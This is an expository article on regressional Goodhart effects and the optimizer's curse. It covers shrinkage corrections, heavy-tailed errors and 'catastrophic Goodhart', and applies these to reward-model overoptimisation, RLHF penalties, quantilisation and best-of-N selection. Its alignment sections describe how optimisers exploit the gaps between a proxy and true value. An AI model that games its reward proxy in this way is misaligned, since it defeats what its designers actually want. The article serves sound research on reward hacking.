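# Regressional Goodhart effects and optimisation restricted to in-distribution actions

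## What goes wrong when a noisy measure is optimised?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in other fields, with examples such as teachers who teach to the test, armies that count bodies, and animals whose courtship displays no longer reflect their fitness. AI developers worry about the law because they usually train a system to maximise a score, and the score seldom measures exactly what they want.

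The term "Goodhart effect" covers several distinct failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The simplest, the regressional kind, requires only that the measure contain some error. It can occur even when nobody games the measure and nothing unexpected happens.

### A proxy with error in it

Suppose a coach picks a basketball team by height alone. What the coach wants is skill: call that the true value, V. What the coach has is height, which serves as the proxy, U. Put both on a common scale, for instance by counting how many standard deviations a person stands above or below the average, and the difference between them is the error, X. So

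U = V + X.

The error X is the difference between a person's height and their skill, so it can be large even when height is measured perfectly. It is large and positive for a tall man with poor coordination, and large and negative for a short, brilliant player.

Height helps in basketball, and a team of tall people will usually beat a team picked at random. But the people ranked highest by U have a large V + X, which usually means that both V and X are large. So the chosen players are better than average but predictably worse than their height suggests. A player of 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) has won the most valuable player award in the NBA, the American professional league, while a seven-foot man picked at random from the general population would probably not make a professional team.

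Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains it with exam scores. Students with extremely high midterm marks tend to get less extreme marks on the final, even though they have not become less able. Their midterm marks partly reflected temporary influences, such as a lucky choice of questions, that are unlikely to combine in the same way again.

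Errors tend to cancel out across a large group, but not among the people selected from it for their high scores. *Regressive research*, a paper about experiments on unconscious mental processes, gives the extreme case of a test no better than a coin toss. People sorted by such a test are, as a group, average on everything else. Most proxies are better than a coin toss but imperfect. If the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with the same spread, then on average half of the top scorer's lead over the group average is error.

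*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the coach as predictably disappointed. An estimate of skill can be right on average over all candidates and still be too high, on average, for the candidate with the highest estimate.

### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then presented simple formal models of them. In these models, a decision-maker optimises by accepting only the states of the world in which the proxy reaches some threshold c. Optimising harder means raising c.

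The coach's case is an example of *regressional Goodhart*. The proxy is the true value plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy score favours high noise as well as high true value.

*Extremal Goodhart* is the failure that arises because the usual relation between proxy and true value no longer holds at very high proxy values.

*Causal Goodhart* arises when the proxy is correlated with the true value but does not cause it, so forcing the proxy up does not change the true value, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

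*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when other agents manipulate the proxy for their own ends. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials who wanted fewer rats paid a bounty on rat tails, and people farmed rats to collect it.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart are easy to confuse because both can occur when someone merely chooses the highest-scoring option from a fixed set. However, they behave very differently as selection gets stronger.

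### Telling the regressional effect from the extremal one

In a purely regressional case of Goodhart's law, each possible action has a proxy score U and a true value V, which follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. Someone draws k actions at random and keeps the one with the highest U. As k grows, both the U and the V of the chosen action rise on average, though V always lags behind U.

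Garrabrant (2017), in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, keeps only the points of the cloud that lie inside a disc, U² + V² < n, for some large n. The edge of the disc represents a limit on what is feasible, and so few points lie beyond it that removing them hardly changes the correlation. As k grows, the winning draw at first improves in both U and V, as before. With enough draws, though, it approaches the point on the edge with the highest U, where U = √n and V = 0, because the shape of the boundary now determines the winner rather than the correlation.

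Suppose the score U and the true value V are measured in standard deviations from their averages, have a correlation of 0.8, and are confined to a disc of radius 5. An action with score U then typically has a true value near 0.8U, until U reaches about 3.9 and V about 3.1. Beyond that, the edge of the disc forces V down. An action with U = 4.5 cannot have a V above 2.2, and at U = 4.9 the limit is 1.0. At U = 5, V is zero, which is the average for all actions, so the most extreme selection does no better than a single random draw does on average. Mild selection almost never gets that far, because actions with scores near 5 are extremely rare.

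The same post gives a starker example with no noise. Let U be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, each equally likely, and let V be the remainder when U is divided by 1,000. V equals U except at U = 1,000, where V is 0. The correlation between U and V is about 0.99, but maximising U selects 1,000, the only value where they differ.

A random seven-footer is a somewhat disappointing basketball recruit. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet. He would have struggled to play at all, and nobody could have predicted that from the trend among ordinary tall people.

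Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two routes to this kind of failure. In the first, the designer's model of the relation was only approximate. Someone fits a simple curve that omits terms too small to matter in the observed range, and selection then moves the system to where those terms dominate. In the second, the model is correct in the region the designer observed, but the relation changes outside it. For example, an instrument for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so measured wind speed no longer predicts damage well at the speeds that do the most damage.

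Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. With well-behaved noise, the regressional shortfall follows the same pattern in the middle of the range as near the top, so a designer can estimate it in advance from ordinary data. Extremal Goodhart can occur with little or no warning, because the proxy may look sound under weak optimisation.

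### The most benign and the hardest to avoid

Garrabrant judged regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid. He considered it benign because the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value, even though the score overstates that value. The effect appears whenever the proxy differs at all from the true value, and Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. A designer can shrink it with a better proxy. It also helps to choose an option using one proxy and evaluate it using a second whose errors are independent of the first's, much as machine learning researchers hold back part of their data for testing.

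In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a learned score and compared it with a separate "gold" score that stood in for the true value. They note that the gold score would always rise with the learned score if regressional Goodhart with simple independent noise were the only effect. It did not always rise in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise had some other shape or another of Garrabrant's mechanisms was involved.

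The noise could have a different distribution, and "most benign" holds only for some distributions. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, keep the set-up U = V + X, with an error independent of the true value, and change only how often very large errors occur. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of V, very hard selection yields no gain in true value.

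### Does regression to the mean count as Goodhart's law?

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes that the regressional effect is a form of Goodhart's law. It argues that if the term means only that nobody can perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure, then it is obvious and is not what the law says. In the range of heights where taller players are better on average, height was a decent but imperfect guide to skill before the coach relied on it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall, so no regularity has collapsed. The post's preferred definition covers only failures beyond the irreducible error that comes with any imperfect correlation.

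Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. Whether this happens with well-behaved noise depends on what "collapse" means. Let V and X again be independent and normal with equal spread. The correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top one per cent by U, because these candidates have nearly the same score and most of the remaining variation in V is unrelated to it. Yet the slope is unchanged, so an extra point of U still brings half a point of V on average, at the top of the range as in the middle. The post treats the fall in correlation as a technicality, which seems fair. It is less definite about a related fact, that the very best on one measure are seldom the very best on another even when the two are highly correlated. People find this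 surprising, and the post accepts that a definition based on that surprise could be sensible.

Other writers define Goodhart's law more broadly. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong takes the simplest version of the law to be any difference between maximising a proxy and maximising the real objective, which includes the regressional effect by definition. *Goodhart’s Curse*, an article on AI alignment, combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to look better than it is. It claims that a powerful optimiser of a proxy U will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds the true value V.

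Heavy-tailed errors are a better reason for inclusion than any argument about wording. The objection assumes that a higher U goes with a higher V on average. Thomas and Kwa show that this can fail even when the proxy differs from the true value only by independent noise, and the measure then stops being a good one at its highest values. A definition that excluded noise would also exclude this failure. The objection therefore holds for normal noise but not in general.

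### Keeping to familiar actions

If a proxy fails only far from the cases where people have checked it, as in extremal Goodhart, a system could avoid the failure by staying near those cases. Garrabrant advised choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it lies in a domain drastically different from the one in which the designer learned the proxy. He named quantilisation as one way to do this, in which the system picks at random from the top slice of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best option. He proposed this only for the extremal effect. The central questions about all such restrictions are whether keeping a system close to familiar behaviour also limits other Goodhart failures, and how much of the benefit of optimising the designer gives up.

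A *base distribution*, written γ, is a probability distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions a human would take in the same position. An *in-distribution action* is one to which γ gives non-negligible probability. For a system that answers letters from a firm's customers, γ might be the distribution of replies that the firm's own staff write. An apology with a refund would then be in-distribution, while a letter that no employee would send would be out of distribution even if it scored very well.

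Demski and Garrabrant trust the distribution as a whole rather than each action in it. They require only that the proxy's average error under the trusted distribution be small, so they don't need to estimate the error at any single point. They compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search that optimises as hard as it can might end up with only bad ones.

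Developers of language models already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly train a model to score well on a measure learned from human judgements, with a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*). They hope that balancing the score against the penalty will give good results even though the learned measure contains errors.

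How much it helps to restrict a system to in-distribution actions depends partly on where the errors are. The restriction can keep the system away from the tip of Garrabrant's disc, but ordinary actions carry errors too, so a system that ranks them by the proxy U will still tend to pick the ones whose scores are too high.

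## How large is the shortfall, and does it lead to the wrong choice?

The size of the regressional shortfall depends on how widely the true values and the errors vary, but size alone doesn't determine whether the shortfall leads to the wrong choice.

### The shrinkage formula

Suppose each option's true value V and error X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances var(V) and var(X). The designer sees only the score U = V + X and wants to know E[V | U = u], the average true value of the options that score u.

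To find it, split V into a multiple of the score and a remainder R:

V = bU + R.

Pick b so that R is uncorrelated with U. This makes b the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because X is independent of V, the covariance is just var(V), while the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). For jointly normal quantities, zero correlation implies independence, so R averages zero whatever the score is. Only the multiple of the score remains:

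E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the average. The multiplier is the share of the variance in scores that is due to differences in true value. It is 0.5 when errors and true values have equal variance, and 0.8 when the error variance is a quarter of the true-value variance. If the average isn't zero, the multiplier applies to each score's distance from the average.

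### A choice among 100 options

Suppose true value and error each have a variance of 1, and the designer picks the highest-scoring of 100 options. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation 1) is about 2.51 on average. Scores have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the top score is about 3.55 on average. By the formula, half of that is true value, about 1.77, and the other half is error. The best of the 100 options is worth about 2.51 on average.

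| Number of options | Top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The highest of n standard normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is crude for small n (it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51 for 100 options), but it shows how slowly the maximum grows. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds about 0.52 to the shortfall, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43.

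With equal variances, the shortfall equals the gain in true value. The two stay equal as options are added, because everything in the table grows in the same proportion. On average, the top-scoring option has about 71 per cent of the true value of the best option, however many options there are. This fraction is the correlation between score and true value.

### The optimizer's curse

This kind of disappointment does not depend on normal distributions. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered analysts who estimate the value of several plans and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero for any given true value. Smith and Winkler showed that the recommended plan should still disappoint on average, and named this effect the optimizer's curse.

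*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof in two steps. Call the option with the highest score A and the option with the highest true value B.

1. B is worth at least as much as A. So A's score minus A's true value is at least A's score minus B's true value.
2. A scores at least as high as B. So A's score minus B's true value is at least B's score minus B's true value.

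The last quantity is B's error. Noise doesn't affect which option is B, so this error averages zero, and A's overestimate must average zero or more. It averages more than zero if noise sometimes makes a worse option score highest. The argument holds even if the errors are not independent or equally large.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of which is error. With ten options the average is 1.54, and the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty.

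The expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. If the three options are instead worth −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best one 73 per cent of the time. The original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, traced that figure to a simulation error and raised it to 0.54. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the analyst is right 92 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21, about four times the figure first published. Disappointment therefore falls more slowly as the true values spread out than the original figures suggested, and an analyst who usually chooses correctly can still be noticeably too optimistic.

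The curse is milder when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the error doesn't favour any plan over the others. When two equally good options have perfectly correlated errors, picking the one with the higher estimate produces no disappointment on average.

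Economists study a closely related effect in auctions, called the winner's curse. If several contractors bid for a job and their cost estimates contain errors, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost. The mathematics is similar, but the contractor may lose money as well as being disappointed, because the contract price depends on the mistaken estimate.

### Overestimating the winner and picking the wrong one

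The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the "curse" is in the forecast, not the decision. His example is a plan with many branches, where someone picks the better-looking of two options at each branch and averages the estimates to value the whole plan. Averaging does not cancel the errors, because each choice favours the option whose error makes it look better. The estimated value of the plan is therefore too high, even though each choice was sensible.

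In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the distinction precise for experimenters who adopt the treatment with the best result. They compare the winner's score with its own true value and with the true value of the best treatment, and define regret as the true value lost by not adopting the best treatment. In the 100-option example, the top score exceeds the winner's true value by 1.77 and the best option's true value by 1.04. The regret is the difference, 0.73.

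Shrinking the scores does not reduce this regret when all options have equally noisy scores. Halving every score turns 3.55 into an accurate forecast of 1.77 but leaves the ranking unchanged. No other way of using the scores would do better, because the top-scoring option still has the highest expected true value.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal (2026), simulates ranking 30 charity programmes by their estimated effects. The true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in the estimates are half as large. The top estimate was typically about 25 per cent too high, and the top scorer was the best programme in only a narrow majority of runs. titotal still advises choosing the top scorer in this case.

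Berman and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion by simulating experiments with two treatments. Whenever the treatments differed, choosing by the raw averages gave the lowest regret. But for forecasting the winner's value, cross-fitting was the least biased method when the treatments were similar. It uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate, then swaps the parts. When the treatments differed greatly, the winner's raw average was the better forecast.

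An inflated forecast does lead to a bad decision when the alternative has a reliably known value. Suppose the designer in the 100-option example already has a system worth exactly 2. The top newcomer scores 3.55 and looks like a large improvement, but it is worth only 1.77 on average, so switching loses an average of 0.23. Berman and his co-authors discuss companies in this position, which test new versions of a product against an established one. They warn that correcting the inflated estimate can make it too variable for the company to tell whether to switch.

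### When some scores are noisier than others

Some scores are more reliable than others, and the established system is an extreme case of this general problem. Suppose two options are compared, with the variance of true value still 1 and its average still zero. One scores 4 with an error variance of 4, so its multiplier is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and its expected true value is 0.8. The other scores only 3 but is the much better choice, because its error variance of 0.25 gives it a multiplier of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and an expected true value of 2.4.

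Picking the top score tends to favour the noisiest options, since they have the best chance of a very large lucky error. In a second version of titotal's simulation, 15 of the 30 programmes were "speculative", with the same average true effect as the rest but errors four times as large. The top scorer was speculative 93 per cent of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

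titotal then applied the multipliers, 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones. The corrected ranking chose a well-studied programme in 90 per cent of runs, and it saved more lives on average than any of the other strategies. A few speculative programmes scored so high that they were worth choosing even after the correction, and a blanket ban would have missed them.

The multiplier depends on the size of the errors relative to the spread of true effects. If one class of programme has errors twice as large as another's and true effects that are also twice as spread out, both classes get the same multiplier. A field with poor evidence may therefore need little correction if its best and worst projects differ enormously.

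### The Bayesian correction and what it needs

Smith and Winkler's remedy generalises this calculation. Before looking at the scores, the analyst specifies a prior (a probability distribution for the true values) and how accurate the scores are. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each option's posterior mean, which is its expected true value given the scores, and chooses the option with the highest. With normal distributions and independent options, the posterior mean is the shrunken score.

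If the prior is right, choosing the option with the highest posterior mean does not bring the optimizer's curse back. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it should, since posterior means are just a new set of estimates. Raw scores are unbiased for a given true value, meaning that repeated measurements of the same option average out to its value. Posterior means are instead unbiased for given scores, because the true values across all cases with the same scores average out to the posterior mean. The analyst chooses by looking at the scores, so only the second property still holds after the choice.

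A Bayesian therefore makes no extra adjustment for having picked the winner. Senn (2008) calls this Dawid's selection paradox because it conflicts with standard frequentist practice and perhaps with many Bayesians' intuition, though he does not think it reveals a fault in Bayesian reasoning. Only the prior protects against overestimating the winner, so the risk is that the prior is wrong.

An analyst often has no obvious prior but does have many scores, and these contain information about it. If the scores have a variance of 2 and repeated measurements show an error variance of 1, then the true values must have a variance of about 1. *Tweedie's formula* goes further, since it requires normal errors of known size but no assumption about the shape of the prior:

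E[V | U = u] = u + var(X) · (slope of the logarithm of the density of scores at u).

In the 100-option example the slope is −u/2, so the formula gives u/2, as before. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), by the statistician Bradley Efron, examines the formula's merits and limits. Geneticists use the formula to correct the estimated effects of gene variants that stood out among many others (*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes the procedure). It requires an estimate of the density of scores near the very top, which is difficult to make because there are few scores there.

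*SAGE* (2026) applies the same correction to a system that repeatedly tests several candidate prompts and promotes the one with the largest measured improvement. Adding up those measured improvements would exaggerate the total progress, so the paper shrinks each one according to how noisy its measurement was. The shrinkage was substantial because the noise was larger than the real differences between candidates.

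Outside such well-measured settings, the inputs are hard to get. titotal points out that a charity evaluator never observes true effects, so it cannot easily separate their spread from the spread of the errors. Errors may also be correlated, which would make a correction that assumes independence too large. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly for reasons like these. It believes its scrutiny already reduces the effect. It does discount some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because that estimate depends mostly on one experiment. titotal thinks a full correction on top of this discount would count some of the same error twice, but is not convinced that scrutiny alone is enough if one programme remains much more uncertain than another.

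A correction that is too rough for forecasting may still be good enough for choosing. In the comparison between scores of 4 and 3, the noisier option becomes the better bet only if its error variance is below about 0.67, when the designer had assumed 4, or if the variance of true values is above 11 instead of 1. The assumed average matters too. If similar options were typically worth more than about 2.7, a reliable 3 would be unremarkable, and the noisy 4 would be the better choice.

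### Better proxies and second measurements

Even after using shrinkage to make the most of a given proxy, a designer can make a better choice by improving the proxy. If the designer in the 100-option example halves the standard deviation of the error, the top scorer's expected value rises from 1.77 to 2.24, and the shortfall drops from 1.77 to 0.56. To do this, the designer needs to know where the error comes from, but not how large it is.

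Suppose the designer chooses by the first score and then measures only the winner again, with an independent error. The new score averages 1.77, which is what the winner is worth. This requires no prior or estimate of the noise, and it takes one extra measurement instead of 100. But it corrects only the forecast, since the designer has already made the choice.

If the designer instead measures all 100 options twice and chooses the one with the highest average score, the winner is worth about 2.05. This is a better choice, but the winner's average score is about 3.07, which is again too high because both measurements influenced the choice. The designer would need a third measurement of the winner to forecast its value without this bias.

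Researchers with a fixed amount of data can split it, choosing with one part and estimating with the other. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes a version for genetics that repeats the split many times with random subsamples. Splitting tends to make the final choice worse if that choice rests on only part of the data. If the scores in the 100-option example came from data that the designer then split in half, each half would have twice the error variance, and the winner would be worth about 1.45 instead of 1.77. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) avoid splitting by calculating estimates and confidence intervals that account for the selection directly. In the simulations by Berman and his co-authors, however, a hybrid version of this method gave intervals wider than necessary.

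The second measurement helps only if its error is independent of the first's. The basketball coach could get such a measurement by watching the players, but a better ruler would not help.

### When taking the top score is right

The ranking can be trusted if E[V | U = u] rises with u. In that case, if the options come independently from the same population and the designer knows only their scores, the top scorer has the highest expected value and is the right choice, however large the shortfall. The condition always holds for normal errors of equal variance, because the shrinkage multiplier is positive, but it may fail for errors of other shapes.

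It can even fail when every error is normal, if some options are noisier than others and the designer cannot tell which. In titotal's mixture of programmes with the labels removed, a programme that scores 225 has about a 30 per cent chance of being well studied, and its expected true effect is about 86 lives. A programme that scores 340 is almost certainly speculative, because a well-studied one would hardly ever score so high, and its expected effect is only about 80 lives. Over that range, the expected effect falls as the score rises. It then climbs again at still higher scores, reaching about 100 lives at a score of 500. With the labels restored, the designer can apply the right multiplier to each programme, and the one with the highest corrected score again has the highest expected effect.

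## When does selecting harder stop helping?

With independent normal errors of equal variance, a designer always gains by choosing from more options. Other kinds of error can make the gain level off, vanish or turn into a loss. The outcome depends mainly on how quickly very large errors become rarer as their size increases, and on whether the error depends on the true value.

### One extreme part or two moderate parts

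If two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres (13 feet 9 inches), both are almost certainly very tall, at around 2.1 metres each, because a 2.5-metre person paired with a 1.7-metre person would be far rarer. If two strangers have a combined wealth of a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

Height is light-tailed and wealth is heavy-tailed. If two independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is light-tailed, add up to 10, the split 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 and 0. For a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but heavy-tailed, 10 and 0 is about six times as likely as 5 and 5. If two draws from this t-distribution add up to 100, the split 100 and 0 is over 40,000 times as likely as 50 and 50. The exponential distribution is the borderline case, where every split between two positive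 parts is equally likely.

A score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a huge score probably consists of a huge error and an ordinary true value.

### Opposite limits for light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues mainly prove theorems about penalties for moving away from a base model, but they also study a designer who picks at random among the options that score at least t. They ask what happens to the expected true value, E[V | U ≥ t], as t grows. Both of their answers assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

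In the light-tailed case, as t grows, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible relative to the chance of an error above t. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition. If V also has no upper limit, its expected value among the accepted options grows without limit.

The proof works for any level c, however high. An option worth less than c needs an error above t − c to pass, while an option worth more than c + 1 needs an error of only t − c − 1. As t rises, the larger error becomes ever rarer relative to the smaller one, so the share of accepted options worth less than c falls towards zero.

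The heavy-tailed case has two conditions:

- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent errors add up to more than x approaches twice the chance that a single error exceeds x. In other words, a very large sum nearly always comes from one of its parts alone.
- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power p greater than 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t must become negligible relative to the chance that X exceeds t.

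Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] goes back to E[V], the average over all options. The selected option has a very high score but is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Lognormal and power-law errors can both cause it.

### Why the heavy-tailed error wins

An option with true value v passes the threshold t only if its error X is at least t − v. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each true value by a factor proportional to P(X ≥ t − v). Whether selecting harder helps depends on how much this factor favours high values of v.

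For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 10, an option worth 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as an option worth 0. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the option worth 1 is only 1.37 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000 it is only 0.3 per cent more likely to pass, because an error with this heavy a tail is almost as likely to exceed 1,000 as 999.

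The proof turns this into a limit by dividing the possible true values into four regions. The boundaries depend on a quantity h that grows slowly as t increases. In one illustration, t is 25 and h is 4.

- **V below −h.** Such bad options were rare to begin with, and the threshold makes them rarer.
- **V between −h and h.** Nearly all options lie here. The error's tail is too flat to change their relative probabilities, so their average stays about the same.
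- **V between h and t − h.** To pass, an option here needs both a fairly large true value and a fairly large error, which is much less likely than one extreme error.
- **V above t − h.** These options pass mostly on merit. Each is worth roughly t or more, so even a few would raise the average noticeably. The second condition makes them rare enough not to matter.

As t grows, only the region between −h and h still counts, and its average approaches that of all options.

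Very hard selection can remove the whole gain, but it does no worse on average than choosing at random unless the error depends on the true value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, proves this lower bound. If the error is fixed at x, an option passes when V is at least t − x, and the average of V above a cut-off is never lower than its overall average. This is true for each x, so it is true overall.

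### Before the limit

Designers choose from a finite number of options, so they need to know when the decline starts. Kwa and colleagues simulated drawing up to 65,536 options and keeping the one with the highest score. The errors had half the standard deviation of the true values, which gives a correlation of about 0.89 between score and true value. With normal errors, the true value of the winner kept rising as the number of options grew. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose at first and then fell, and in five of six such cases it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 options. The correlation was the same whether or not the true value fell, so it could not have been used to predict the decline. When the errors came from the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never helped much.

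*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) explains how true value can fall while the score rises. Power-law errors that exceed a high level tend to exceed it by a lot, and the excess grows with the level. Suppose the density of errors falls as 1/x⁵, so that errors above x average 4x/3, and options need a score of at least 10 to pass. An option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its error and score both average 13.3. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, so if it passes, its error averages 12 and its score averages 13. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

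Exponential errors, the borderline case, produce a plateau instead. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation as the true values, about 0.29. Once the threshold exceeds 1, the accepted options have an average true value of 0.74, and raising the threshold further doesn't change it.

The tail of the true value also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the true value and the error both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers approaches 1. Hard selection then works better than moderate selection, because only an option with an exceptional true value could score so high.

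They could not solve the case of evenly spread true values with lognormal errors. Their numerical results suggested that, as selection gets harder, true value rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Any second rise must be temporary, because the theorem on heavy tails covers this case and implies that true value eventually returns to the average.

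In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. They assumed that true value has an upper limit and that the error in the score is independent of true value. As N grows, the true value of the selected output approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are exponential-type, and falls back to the average if they are heavy-tailed. The shape of the error's tail determines whether true value eventually declines, while the correlation between score and true value affects how soon.

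In their simulations with up to 512 options, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom made the selected option's true value clearly decline at every correlation tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512 options, although it must eventually fall. So an error can be heavy-tailed and still cause no decline at any number of options a designer could use in practice.

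### Light-tailed errors that depend on the true value

The guarantee for light tails needs independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that it isn't enough for the errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Let the true value V follow a standard normal distribution. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4. Otherwise there is no error.

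An option can get a high score because it is truly that good, or because it is mediocre and its score has a large error. About one option in a billion scores above 6 on merit, but about one in 800 does so because of error, so nearly all of the very high-scoring options are mediocre.

| Options accepted | Threshold t | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0 |
| Top 37 per cent | 1 | 0.74 |
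| Top 3 per cent | 3.5 | 0.31 |
| Top 0.13 per cent | 6 | 0.41 |
| Limit | ∞ | 1 |

Kwa and colleagues state the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1. With a normal error, options with larger true values between −1 and 1 are more likely to pass, so the accepted options concentrate near V = 1 as the threshold rises. The example still supports their point, because with an independent normal error the expected true value would have grown without limit. The late recovery is of no practical use, because to get back to 0.74 the designer would need a threshold that fewer than one option in a hundred billion passes.

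Other kinds of dependence make selection worse than random. Gui and colleagues prove that if true value is bounded and the errors are normal with a spread that varies with true value, very hard selection picks options at whatever true value has the noisiest scores. If bad options are the hardest to measure, the winner will be a bad option. In their simulations of this kind, one proxy that failed had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so an ordinary test of how well it orders options would have given a reassuring result.

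El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which the expected true value falls without limit. The errors have the same mean, zero, and the same variance at every level of true value, but their tails are heavier for worse options. Checking their mean and variance would not reveal the problem, because only rare, extreme errors cause it.

### Benign, weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify cases by the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, so that further optimisation is harmful.

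By this standard, even independent normal errors produce a weak form, although the true value keeps rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore also examines how the true value changes as the threshold rises.

| Form | Correlation among the selected | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
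| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

The two papers use "strong" differently. An independent power-law error can make the correlation negative, which counts as strong in the 2024 paper. But the expected true value then returns to its average, not its minimum, so the case is only weak by the 2025 paper's definition. Selection with an independent error is never worse than random, so the 2025 strong form requires dependence between the error and the true value.

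Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption and analyse two cases. In the first, V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, and for a high threshold t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c).

This is the shrinkage formula with a covariance added. They conclude that the effect stays benign if the true value varies more than the error does. That condition guarantees var(V) + c is positive, but without it the sum can be negative. If var(V) = 1, var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a point. A designer would probably notice this, though, because such a proxy is negatively correlated with true value across all options, not just the highest-scoring ones.

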